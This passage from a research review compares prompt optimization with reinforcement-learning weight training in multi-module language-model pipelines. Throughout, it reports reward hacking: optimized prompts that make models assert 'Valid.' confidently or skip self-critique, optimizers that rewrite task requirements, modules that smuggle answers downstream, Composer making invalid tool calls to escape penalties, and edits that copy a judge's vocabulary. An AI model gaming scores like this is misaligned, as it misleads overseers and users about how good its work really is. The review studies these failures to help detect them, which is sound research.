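Among models that used the exploits often, the exploits were stated more consistently in GEPA's prompts than in the trained models' reasoning. The prompts were usually blunt. For example, the highest-scoring one for Word Chain included the instruction "STATE 'Valid.' CONFIDENTLY for each connection."

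Three of the four versions of GEPA told the optimizer to look for exploits, because the optimizer models otherwise seemed reluctant to suggest them. Prompts from those versions might state exploits more often simply because the researchers had asked for them. In Hinted MMLU, the request made almost no difference. In Word Chain it mattered more. When models used the exploit more than 60% of the time, the rates were:

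| Text that the judge read | Exploit stated |
|---|---|
| GEPA prompts, optimizer told to look for exploits | 93% |
| GEPA prompts, ordinary instructions | 32% |
| Reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning | 1% |

The 32% comes from a single run because ordinary GEPA rarely found the exploit. It still suggests that a prompt can often produce unwanted behaviour without openly describing it.

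The design of the comparison also favors prompts. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, so the trained models could use them without mentioning them. For more complex exploits, the researchers expect prompts to be about as informative as written reasoning.

The choice of judge also affected the results. In Targeted Sycophancy, GPT-5 found the exploit 45% of the time in the reasoning of the trained models that exploited most heavily. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that Claude Opus 5 would have found it about 75% of the time, which would narrow GEPA's lead but not remove it.

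They next had a language model delete the parts of each prompt that encouraged the exploit. In all three environments, measured reward and use of the exploit fell, and performance on the intended task improved. The figures for Word Chain show how much these changes depended on what the editing model knew. True reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the average of a score for the chain itself and a score for honest self-criticism.

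| Word Chain prompts | Responses using the exploit | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| As optimized | 47.0% | 0.392 |
| Edited with a description of the exploit | 24.7% | 0.492 |
| Edited with only a general definition of exploits | 43.4% | 0.412 |

Editing guided by a description of the exploit halved how often it was used. The rise in honest self-criticism accounts for the whole gain in true reward, so the quality of the chains must have stayed about the same. The deleted lines had apparently been raising the score without improving the chains.

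When given only a general definition, the editing model did not remove instructions such as "Do NOT include critique". This instruction looks like an ordinary formatting rule unless the reader knows that every user message asks for a critique. In the other two environments, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

Some instructions encouraged an exploit indirectly. In one version of Hinted MMLU, the hint is code that seems to check the answer. Describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the answer from that code more often. In an early version of Word Chain, one instruction banned weak links while another required chains of exactly three words. The model usually wrote a three-word chain with a weak link and didn't mention the weakness.

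A prompt also doesn't need to teach what the model already does. In that early version of Word Chain, the model rarely criticized itself under any prompt, so the optimized prompts didn't have to discourage self-criticism. Similarly, if the Everest Decomposer already wrote "Nepal" in nearly every run, its optimized prompt might not tell it to name countries.

### Prompts that change the rules

These environments were built to reward exploits. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) looked for similar behaviour on 148 writing tasks from an existing benchmark, each with requirements a program can check. The optimizer rewrote each task's prompt to help GPT-4o meet the requirements reliably.

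TextGrad changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65" in one prompt, and in others it banned words that the task allowed. PrefPO, the researchers' own method, compares two outputs and rewrites the prompt behind the worse one. A stricter version also tells the optimizer to make minimal changes. A judge model flagged prompts that seemed to game the requirements:

| Optimizer | Prompts flagged | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts |
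|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 86% | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37% | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, minimal changes | 31% | 75.7% |

The judge also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, so the differences between methods are more reliable than the absolute rates. Some of the flagged changes are fairly harmless, since a response with 65 sentences satisfies a minimum of 50. Singhal and colleagues did not compare the judge's verdicts with human ones, and they did not test GEPA for this behaviour. TextGrad's lead over PrefPO in tasks passed was well within the margin of error, so its extra gaming brought little clear benefit.

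GEPA can also write lessons about a checker. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that a coding agent's system prompt grew from 5 lines to 195 over two phases of optimization. The additions included advice for individual tasks, and one listed strings that the checker looks for in the output. Anyone who read the prompt could see that this advice was about passing a particular check.

A changed requirement is harder to spot. If TextGrad changes "at least 50" to "exactly 65", someone who sees only the new prompt would reasonably assume that the task calls for 65 sentences. This could be a problem in pipelines, where a module's prompt may be the only written description of its job. If an optimizer deletes the rule against naming Nepal, a Decomposer that writes "Nepal" no longer breaks any written rule. Developers therefore need to keep the original prompt, or a separate local standard,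 to detect role drift.

### When several prompts change together

The experiments on wrong answers, exploits and changed requirements each tuned one prompt for one model. In a pipeline, an instruction's effect can depend on other modules' prompts, so reading each prompt separately may not be enough to understand that effect.

Suppose an optimizer adds "put the most important name last" to the Decomposer's prompt, and "if unsure, answer with the last name in the question" to the Solver's. Each looks like harmless advice. Together, they let the Decomposer pass an answer to the Solver in a fixed position. With invented success rates, the combinations might look like this:

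| | Old Solver prompt | New Solver prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old Decomposer prompt | 60% | 58% |
| New Decomposer prompt | 59% | 78% |

Either change alone slightly lowers success, so a developer who tested them separately might dismiss both as useless. Together they raise success by 18 points. The Decomposer is now supplying the answer, though this isn't written in either prompt.

MIPRO could find such a pair directly because it searches over combinations. GEPA would find it less easily, since the first edit would have to pass the three-question test by luck, as about a third of useless edits do. The second edit would then bring a real improvement. GEPA's record of edits would help a developer by showing that the Solver's new instruction passed only after the Decomposer's was in place.

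There is evidence that harmless-looking text can interact badly with an ordinary instruction. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, looking for additions that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt had a few facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins scattered among the usual instructions. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, and most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. A reader might have noticed that the facts were irrelevant, but could hardly have predicted this effect.

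Prompts in a multi-agent system can also pick up information that the designers left out. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes GEPA runs that optimized agents' prompts for team success. Neither the agents nor GEPA's feedback included the label that marked unsafe cases, but the optimized prompts used other signals that helped predict it. Telling the agents the label directly was then less valuable. To understand such a prompt, a reader has to know both its instructions and what the agent was supposed to see.

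GEPA's HotpotQA prompts transferred successfully from Qwen3-8B to GPT-4.1 Mini, but they were transferred as a complete set, so some prompts could still depend on others in ways this test wouldn't reveal. GEPA's merge step tests this dependence more directly because it mixes modules from different candidates. With GPT-4.1 Mini, allowing merges raised scores on three of the four benchmarks with several modules but lowered HotpotQA accuracy from 69.00% to 65.67%. With Qwen3-8B, only HotpotQA improved. Each run could include at most five merges, and Agrawal and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the timing and budget of the merges, so these scores can't show how much the prompts depended on one another.

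A developer could measure that dependence by restoring the original prompts one at a time and then in combination. A pipeline with four modules has 16 combinations of old and new prompts. Testing each on 300 questions would take 4,800 runs, fewer than the 6,871 that GEPA used to optimize the HotpotQA prompts for Qwen3-8B.

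## Direct comparisons of weight training and prompt optimization

A fair comparison changes only the tuning method and keeps the pipeline, model and final score the same. Agrawal and colleagues came close to this with Qwen3-8B, tuning programs for six tasks once with GEPA and once with GRPO. GEPA scored about 6 points higher on average, and its whole lead came from the four programs with more than one module.

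### Six tasks tuned both ways

The program for HoVer searches Wikipedia three times for the articles needed to check a claim. Two of its modules write queries and two summarize. In PUPA, one module rewrites a private request before sending it to an outside model, and another uses the reply to write the answer. The score is higher for good answers and lower when personal information leaks. In IFBench, one module drafts an answer and another rewrites it to follow exact rules, such as using a certain word at least three times. The two mathematics tasks use a single module.

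| Task | Modules | Untuned | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 4 | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 4 | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 2 | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 2 | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 1 | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs on every task. GEPA led by an average of 10.1 points on the programs with several modules and trailed by 2.7 on those with one. The single-module results are less certain because GRPO's lead on AIME is 9 correct answers in 150 attempts at only 30 problems, and the gap on LiveBench-Math is less than one question.

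Credit assignment could explain this pattern. A reflection model can identify from a run's text that the second search missed an article, whereas GRPO gives every call in the run the same reward. But GEPA also received more information, because its feedback on HotpotQA and HoVer listed the missing documents, while GRPO received only a number.

MIPROv2 helps separate these explanations because it receives no descriptions of failures. It still beat GRPO by 12.0 points on HotpotQA and 8.7 on HoVer, so the extra feedback can't be the only reason that prompts did better on those tasks. MIPROv2 did worse than GRPO on three of the other four tasks, and it lowered accuracy on AIME from 27.33% to 20.00%. Its average over the six tasks was 1.1 points below GRPO's. The headline result therefore applies to GEPA and may not hold for other prompt optimizers.

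GEPA's merge step also lowered the IFBench score to 28.23, well below that of the untuned program. The IFBench test uses rules that don't appear in the training data, so prompts that suit the training rules can fail.

The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO also comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs and GRPO used 24,000. GEPA's whole search took 3,593 runs, about a seventh of GRPO's total. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's full search used about 3.5 times fewer runs than GRPO. GEPA's total includes validation runs, which account for most of it, whereas GRPO's 24,000 covers only training (500 steps of 48 runs each) and leaves out the validation checks after every 20 steps.

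### The whole program's reward on every call

Agrawal and colleagues trained the programs with several modules using code from Ziems and colleagues. The method of Ziems and colleagues, multi-module GRPO, gives every module call the whole run's reward and compares calls to the same module across runs. If a run calls a module more than once, the method also groups the calls by order, so the first calls to the query writer form one group and the second calls form another. Ziems and colleagues ran the program 12 times on each question.

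The HoVer program calls a query writer and a note-taker in each of four rounds of searching, which makes up to eight groups per question. Some runs end early, leaving some groups with too few calls. The code can fill the gaps by repeating a call already in the group, along with its reward.

Ziems and colleagues also tried treating each run as one unit, which changes how much weight a short message gets. Suppose the query writer produces 20 tokens and the note-taker produces 180. Grouping by module divides each call's update by its own length, so the two calls count equally. Grouping by run divides both by the total of 200, so the query gets a tenth of the weight. On HoVer with Qwen3-8B, grouping by run scored 75.3, compared with 71.0 for grouping by module. The by-run version also used a different loss and better-tuned batch sizes, so the grouping may not explain the higher score.

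The main experiments grouped by module and covered three tasks. Banking77 asks a single module to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories, PAPILLON is the two-module program for PUPA, and HoVer is the four-round program. Each cell gives the score for Llama 3.1 8B and then for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three seeds:

| Tuning | Banking77 | PAPILLON | HoVer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 / 64.6 | 76.2 / 78.3 | 59.5 / 60.6 | 66.3 |
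| Prompts (MIPROv2) | 59.4 / 65.9 | 83.9 / 78.1 | 63.4 / 69.3 | 70.0 |
| Weights (GRPO) | 63.7 / 64.9 | 83.9 / 83.3 | 60.2 / 71.0 | 71.2 |
| Prompts, then weights | 63.7 / 69.1 | 86.5 / 81.1 | 68.3 / 71.5 | 73.4 |

Ziems and colleagues report relative gains of 7% (4.9 points) from GRPO and 11% (7.1 points) from BetterTogether, which combines GRPO with prompt optimization. GEPA's 6% lead over GRPO is in points, so it can't be compared directly with these percentages.

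Neither weight training nor prompt optimization was consistently better, but weight training with GRPO used about 27 times as much GPU time. GRPO took 18.7 hours on two GPUs, while prompt optimization took 1.4 hours on one.

These results also suggest that GRPO can do better on pipelines than it did in GEPA's tests. GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 10.4 points on the four-round HoVer program, compared with 3.3 points on the three-search one. The four-round experiment had 500 training questions instead of 150, 36,000 runs instead of 24,000, and a different measure of success, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered.

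### Prompts first, then weights

Combining prompt optimization with GRPO was best or tied for best in five of the six result columns. The most striking case was Llama on HoVer, where GRPO added 0.7 points on its own but 4.9 points on top of the gain from prompt optimization.

Ziems and colleagues' explanation is that a policy gradient depends on the quality of its first runs. Suppose the Decomposer in the two-message pipeline sends A ("Nepal") only 2% of the time. It will then send only B in 78% of groups of 12 runs. The updates from successes and failures cancel out in those groups, so the Decomposer learns nothing from them. If a new prompt raises the share of A to 30%, only about 1% of groups will lack it. Prompt edits can make a rare message common in one step, and weight training can then reinforce it.

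It is less clear what the early modules learned from either stage of training. Because all modules shared one adapter, any improvement in the query writer might be a side effect of training the note-taker. The higher score might also come mostly from better notes.

A developer could partly resolve this by using the trained adapter for the query writer's calls and the original weights for everything else. The score would then show how much the new queries help, but not which updates produced them. With separate adapters, which the method allows, the developer could determine both.

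Ziems and colleagues read some of the modules' outputs. For a claim about two actors in a web series, the untuned query writer produced a full question, which retrieved none of the three relevant articles. The prompt-optimized version produced "Alex Wise Iron Fist character", which retrieved two. After GRPO, it listed both actors, the role and the franchise as keywords, which retrieved all three. Keywords work better than sentences with this program's search tool, so the change looks like an adaptation to that tool.

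The note-taker also changed. Given a claim that a field was named after the American football player Eli Manning, the other versions recorded it as fact, although no retrieved passage supported it. The GRPO version noted that the search results didn't mention such a field. This note was more accurate, and it also identified what the query writer needed to look for. The researchers chose these examples from cases where GRPO had beaten both other versions, so the examples don't show how common such changes were.

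### A learned reward for each component

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, used both routes within one system. Their method, Optimas, learns a separate reward for each component, which predicts how its output will affect the final result. To collect training data for one component, it does the following:

1. It runs the system up to that component and samples two different outputs.
2. It continues the run from each output and averages the final scores over repeated attempts.
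3. It labels the output with the higher average y⁺ and the other y⁻.

A language model then learns a reward r by minimizing

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

where σ is the sigmoid function. The loss is small when r ranks the better output well above the worse one.

Optimas tunes each component on its own reward. It updates small trainable models with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and searches over candidate prompts for the rest. It also searches over settings such as the number of passages to retrieve. Optimas keeps a change only if it raises the final score on a small validation set. As the system changes, Optimas collects new comparisons and updates the rewards.

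This reward is local only in that it can score an output without running the rest of the system. Wu and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about how the labels vary, the ideal r is proportional to the expected final score after that output. For the Decomposer, the ideal r would be 0.4α higher for A than for B, where 0.4 is the gap in success rates and α is a positive constant. The resulting gradient is 0.1α towards A, the same direction as the outcome gradient, whereas training on the local standard gave −0.15, towards B.

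With the stronger Solver, the two messages would receive equal learned rewards, but B would still be better by the local standard. A high learned reward therefore doesn't show that the Decomposer is keeping to its role. If it drifts from that role in a way that raises the final score, the learned reward will rise too.

The learned reward can reduce noise. A perfect version would replace the Solver's pass or fail with its average success rate, which would remove the variance that a baseline leaves in the two-message example.

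The real rewards picked the output with the higher expected score in 78% of pairs on average, ranging from 65% in a medical system to 91% in a coding system. Given 20 examples to learn from, GPT-4o was right in 49.5% of pairs, no better than chance. Critics in systems like TextGrad have to make similar judgments about which upstream outputs help, although they can usually read more of the run.

### Five systems and some lower scores

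Wu and colleagues compared Optimas with other methods, using a similar number of runs for each. Their baseline labelled DSPy is MIPRO restricted to rewriting instructions, without worked examples.

| System | Score | Untuned | TextGrad | DSPy | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product recommendation | Accuracy | 21.21 | 20.88 | 18.18 | 24.24 |
| PubMedQA medical questions | Accuracy | 57.46 | 56.96 | 60.26 | 69.13 |
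| STaRK-Prime biomedical search | Rank of correct result | 40.73 | 41.31 | 41.40 | 50.54 |
| HotpotQA | F1 (word overlap) | 33.80 | 24.86 | 44.90 | 50.48 |
| BigCodeBench programming | Tasks passed | 36.67 | 35.71 | 33.81 | 38.92 |

TextGrad scored below the untuned system on four of the five tasks, and DSPy on two. Most of these drops are small. DSPy's amount to about three shopping sessions out of 99 on Amazon and two programs out of 70 on BigCodeBench. But TextGrad's drop of 8.9 points on HotpotQA is much larger than the variation between runs.

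In GEPA's tests, TextGrad raised HotpotQA accuracy by 24 points. Those tests used a different program, a different model and a different version of TextGrad's procedure. An optimizer's result on a dataset in one pipeline is evidently a poor guide to how it will do in another.

Wu and colleagues report that Optimas beat the best baseline by an average of 11.92%, again in relative terms. Their calculation leaves out REINFORCE, which scored 21.89 on Amazon, and the untuned system on BigCodeBench. Including both lowers the average to about 10.6%.

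Optimas could also change settings that the prompt optimizers could not. On PubMedQA, a baseline that chose only each component's model scored 67.93, a gain about 90% as large as Optimas's, without changing a prompt. On HotpotQA, Optimas could change the number of retrieved passages as well as the prompts.

Amazon is the only system in which Optimas trained weights. Two small models summarize the shopper's session and the candidate products, and GPT-4o-mini then predicts the next item. Optimas trained the small models with PPO and tuned GPT-4o-mini's prompt. It beat REINFORCE by 2.4 points, which is again a difference of only two or three sessions, so the result is weak evidence about which approach is better.

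A further experiment on Amazon is more informative about early components. Wu and colleagues tuned only the model that profiles products, using several learned rewards that differed in how well they predicted the final result. The more predictive rewards generally led to better recommendations, and this improvement had to come through the profiles because nothing else was tuned. This is good evidence of shaping, but they did not report whether the profiles became better or worse descriptions of the products.

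Wu and colleagues also prove that Optimas converges, under certain conditions, to a point where no change to a single component would help. This guarantee still allows Optimas to miss improvements. In the earlier example of two prompt changes that help only together, the original pipeline is already such a point, so Optimas could stop there.

### Exploiting a flawed score

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows that weight training doesn't necessarily exploit a flawed score more than prompt optimization does, even though it can change a model's behaviour in more ways.

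Wahi's counterexample has three possible outputs, each starting at probability one-third. All three are worthless, but the second wrongly scores 1. One method can move the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and the other only to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27. The first shift is about 20 times as large by a standard measure of distance between distributions, but it lowers the probability of the overrated output, so the average score can't rise above its starting value of 0.33. The other method can raise it to 0.40.

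In a larger example with five outputs, the results depend on which outputs the flawed score overrates. The untuned system produces the worst output half the time. One flawed score overrates that output, and another overrates two poor outputs that are rare at first. Wahi compares a flexible method, which can shift probability freely among the outputs, with a limited one, which can shift it in only one direction and only so far. These loosely represent weight training and prompting, respectively. The table gives true quality from 0 to 1 after strong optimization. The figure of 0.09 comes from applying Wahi's formula at the same strength as in the other column.

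| Method | Score overrates rare outputs | Score overrates a common output |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Flexible | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Limited | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The limited method does better under the first flaw because it can't concentrate entirely on the rare outputs. Under the second flaw, it can easily produce the bad output, so its limits don't help. The exact figures depend on how hard each method optimizes, and real prompts don't work like this formula, but the example shows that neither method is always better.

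If weight training can produce every behaviour that some set of prompts can, its worst possible exploit is at least as bad as the worst exploit those prompts can produce. But a training run may never find that exploit, while a prompt optimizer might write it into a prompt on its first attempt.

For pipelines, this suggests looking at how close a shortcut is to what the component already does. Cao and colleagues' Decomposer put answers in 14% of its sub-questions before any training, so a short instruction could probably have made that behavior common. A private code between two modules would be much rarer at first, and small weight updates might produce it more easily than prompt edits.

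Exploits can also pass between the two routes. Wahi describes how a prompt makes an exploit more common, selection by score then amplifies it, and further training stores it in the weights. BetterTogether trains weights under prompts that an optimizer has already tuned, so something similar could happen there. If the prompt stage taught the Decomposer to name countries, weight training might make it keep naming them even after someone deletes the instruction.

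Wahi recommends separating three possible reasons for a difference between prompting and reinforcement learning: the behaviours each can produce, how efficiently each searches, and the feedback each receives. Biddulph and Carroll found nearly the opposite of GEPA's headline result. In two of their three environments with flawed scores, no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls. Their ordinary GEPA runs received scores without written feedback, and the models that wrote the prompts seemed unlikely to suggest exploits. Both would make a suitable prompt harder to find, so the result doesn't show that none exists.

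### The same score from different modules

Biddulph and Carroll measured both the tuned model's score and how often it used each exploit, but they tuned a single model, so there was no upstream component to observe. The studies that compared weight training and prompt optimization on pipelines mostly reported final scores.

A final score doesn't show which module changed. Suppose two methods each raise the Everest pipeline's score from 60% to 76%. One makes the Decomposer name Nepal in 90% of runs instead of 50%. The other leaves the Decomposer alone and trains the Solver to handle "#1", raising its success rate with that message from 40% to 72%. The Decomposer no longer does its assigned job in the first pipeline and is unchanged in the second, but a results table would show the same score for both.

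None of these studies measured how well an early module met a local standard before and after weight training and prompt optimization. Researchers could do this by tuning one copy of the Everest pipeline with GRPO and another with GEPA until both reached the same accuracy, then counting the planted answers in each Decomposer's sub-questions.

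## Reports from systems in use

Companies that sell AI agents disclose little about training them to work together. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed papers and company documents up to May 2026. Its clearest public case of a product with a trained coordinator was the agent swarm in Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI and Anthropic describe how Codex and Claude Code run several agents in parallel, but the companies do not say whether they train this coordination.

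Research papers disclose more. Of the 84 papers and systems in Zhang's collection, 51 have a label for their kind of reward. Ten of those give the whole team one shared reward, and 15 use a hybrid of several kinds, which may include a shared one. Zhang chose the entries to illustrate a taxonomy, so these counts don't show how common shared reward is in the field. They are even weaker evidence about products, because only six of the 84 entries are industrial cases.

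### A trained coordinator with frozen helpers

In Moonshot's swarm, an orchestrator model splits up a task, starts helper agents, gives each one a job and combines their results. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes reinforcement learning that updates only the orchestrator. The helpers run on frozen checkpoints from earlier in training, and the orchestrator's training treats their outputs like search engine results. The outcome reward therefore changes how the orchestrator writes assignments, but no gradient passes through the helpers.

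Moonshot froze the helpers because training everything together made credit ambiguous and training unstable. Whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show how well each helper did its job. Freezing the helpers avoids dividing the credit, but their mistakes still add noise to the orchestrator's reward.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

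Here r_perf measures the final result, r_parallel rewards starting helpers, and r_finish rewards the share of assigned jobs that helpers complete. Moonshot added r_parallel because the orchestrator could settle into doing everything itself. Suppose the orchestrator succeeds 60% of the time alone but only 50% of the time with helpers, because it hasn't yet learned to delegate. The outcome reward would then discourage delegation before the orchestrator had enough practice to benefit from it. A bonus worth more than 0.1 for starting helpers would make delegating earn more reward than working alone.

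But a bonus for starting helpers also rewards starting them for no reason, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The r_finish term is meant to prevent this, but an orchestrator could still earn that reward by handing out trivial jobs, much as the model in *MONA* earned reward with trivial tests. Moonshot lowers the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the final result is rewarded.

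Moonshot also limits the length of a run, measured in critical steps. Each stage counts as the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest helper, so the limit favors dividing work evenly. If the orchestrator spends one step handing out three jobs of 10 steps each, the total is 11. If the jobs take 28, 1 and 1 steps, the total is 29, only one fewer than if a single agent did all 30 steps.

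On broad search tasks, the swarm finished up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its F1 score, which penalizes both wrong items and missing ones, was 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for the single agent. This comparison combines the benefit of having helpers with the benefit of training the orchestrator. Separating the two would require testing an untrained orchestrator with the same helpers.

Moonshot's training curves are more relevant because they show accuracy and the amount of parallel work rising together as the orchestrator learns. The helpers have their own frozen weights, so training the orchestrator couldn't have improved them. But the orchestrator also combines the helpers' results, so the gain in accuracy may have come from better use of their work rather than better assignments.

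To save computation, Moonshot first trained the orchestrator with small helpers and later switched to larger ones. This is close to the proposed test of giving the Everest Decomposer a different Solver. If the orchestrator included partial answers in its assignments to the small helpers but stopped after the switch, that would be good evidence that the reward adapts assignments to the models that read them. Accuracy, speed and the number of helpers can't show this, because they don't measure what the assignments contained.

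An outside test suggests that the orchestrator may start more helpers than it can use well. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The early bonus for starting helpers might have had a lasting effect, but Qwen3.5 also ran far more helpers at once than most models, so the cause may not be specific to Moonshot's training.

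Moonshot appears to have kept the design. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a product page for the next version, describes the same frozen helpers and trained orchestrator. A later page, Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, describes a swarm that runs on the newer K3 model and attributes it to the same training method. The maximum number of helpers has grown from 100 to 300.

### Summaries that earn the final reward

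Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains a coding agent called Composer. Long tasks can produce more text than the model can take in at once, so when the text reaches a set length, Composer writes a summary and continues from that instead of the full record. The summary is an upstream message that Composer itself uses in the next stretch of its work.

Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, explain that every token Composer writes during a task receives the final reward, including the tokens in its summaries, so the policy gradient trains the summaries along with the rest of Composer's work. The summaries are ordinary text. They note that researchers have also tried storing the context as vectors, which could let gradients pass through, but that those methods are currently much slower.

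Cursor compared Composer's summaries with those from a carefully tuned prompt. The tuned prompt was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and its summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt contained little more than a request to summarize the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. On Cursor's own coding benchmark, shortening the context caused half as much error with Composer's summaries as with the tuned prompt's, whether Composer summarized after 40,000 tokens or 80,000.

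This is fairly good evidence that training produced a better system for summarizing and continuing. It's weaker evidence that credit for the summaries made them better, because the same weights write and read them. Composer might instead have become better at working from short notes. Cursor could test this by training a second copy with credit for everything except the summaries, as Farquhar and colleagues did with the test-writing step. Swapping summaries between the two copies would then show whether they differed in how well they wrote summaries or how well they used them.

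Cassano and Rush also published one complete summary. Composer wrote it while trying to make the video game Doom run on a simulated processor, reducing more than 100,000 tokens of work to about 1,000. One section covers what is still broken and what is left "to do for the next assistant". It records that no image had ever appeared in tests, suggests possible causes and lists concrete next steps. Composer solved the problem after 170 turns.

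Composer wrote that summary for a reader with a job to do, and included failures as well as progress. But this is one example from a successful run, and the underlying model may have written summaries like this before training. As with the Decomposer, a developer could test for an aim by varying what Composer is told about its reader, such as whether the next assistant can open the files.

The benchmark scores also don't measure whether the summaries were accurate. A faithful summary would mention a failed approach even if omitting it made no difference to the final code. To check for role drift, someone would have to compare summaries from before and after training with the full records they replaced.

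### Corrections added to the final reward

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor supplements the reward for the final result with rewards for coding style and communication, and with penalties for poor tool use, such as making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. Cursor also watched for unplanned habits during training and sometimes added rewards to correct them. At one point, Composer began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

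These additions are a kind of local standard, and they complicate Vendrov's forecast that developers would face strong pressure to optimize only for the outcome. Cursor had a commercial reason to care how Composer works, because its users read the code and the messages. That reason is weaker for text that passes only between models.

Small extra rewards can have large effects if the training formula rescales them. Suppose four attempts all succeed, and a style penalty gives them rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation turns the last attempt's 0.01 shortfall into an advantage of −1.73. In a group where half the attempts succeed and half fail, a failed attempt would get only −1. Cursor left out this division for that reason, and also left out the division by length.

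The successor model, Composer 2.5, needed more specific corrections. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a run can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the final reward is a noisy signal of where the run went wrong. For example, if Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, that one mistake hardly affects the result.

To correct such a mistake, Cursor inserts a short hint where it happened, such as a list of the available tools. The hint changes the model's predictions for that turn. Cursor then trains the model so that its predictions without the hint move closer to its predictions with the hint. This training applies only to that turn, while the final reward still applies to the whole run.

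The same method could keep the Everest Decomposer in its role. A developer could insert a reminder not to name Nepal, then train the Decomposer to write as if the reminder were always there. This would teach the Decomposer the rule directly, whereas Role Anchor preserves the effect a role prompt had before training. Cursor used its method for coding style and communication, among other behaviors, but reported no separate measurement of how well it worked.

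Cursor also trains Composer on rewards from people using the product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test of the approach on Composer 1.5, where different users got different versions, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Unlike most product reports, this one has a control group, but it compares whole models and gives no margins of error.

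Training on users' responses also taught Composer to avoid bad scores. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" that this would spare it a negative reward, but it may not have needed to. If valid calls on a hard task usually end in failure, training makes them less likely, and invalid calls become more common because they aren't penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

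In another case, part of the reward came from Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. It made edits less and less often until Cursor changed the reward. Asking a question is often the right first step, so someone reading one conversation might have seen nothing wrong. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits across many conversations.

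### A prompt edit that copied the judge's vocabulary

Prompt optimization can go wrong in a similar way when the score comes from another model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on months of automatic prompt optimization in production for contract analysis, compliance review and code quality. A language model judged the results, and its judgments were the final measure of whether the system had improved. Wahi found eleven ways this signal failed.

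In one case, the judge checked the system's reasons for its findings. After an edit to the prompt made the system use the judge's preferred vocabulary, the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision, the share of reported defects that were real, did not change. Precision doesn't count missed defects, so the number of defects the system found could still have changed, but Wahi attributes the higher pass rate to the copied wording.

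This edit clearly improved the final score, but it adapted the system's explanations to the grader, so the gain doesn't show that they became more useful to a person or to a later component. Testing the edit on more examples wouldn't have revealed this, because the same grader would have accepted the same vocabulary each time. An acceptance test that also required better precision would have rejected the edit.

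In another failure, corrupted labels led the optimizer to remove correct compliance rules from a prompt. Wrong labels did no detectable harm in the experiments by Melcer and colleagues, perhaps because the general advice that improved their prompts doesn't depend much on the labels. A compliance rule is more specific, and a wrong label can make a correct rule look like the cause of an error.

Wahi did not collect these cases as a controlled comparison, so they can't show how often prompt optimization fails this way or whether weight training would have done better. The vocabulary case was detectable because someone had measured precision separately from the judge's score. The equivalent in a pipeline would be to score each module's messages against its local standard as well as scoring the final output. Such checks seem uncommon even in research on credit assignment. In Zhang's survey of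 that field, only 7 of the 42 fully audited papers addressed how one agent's actions change what another agent does.
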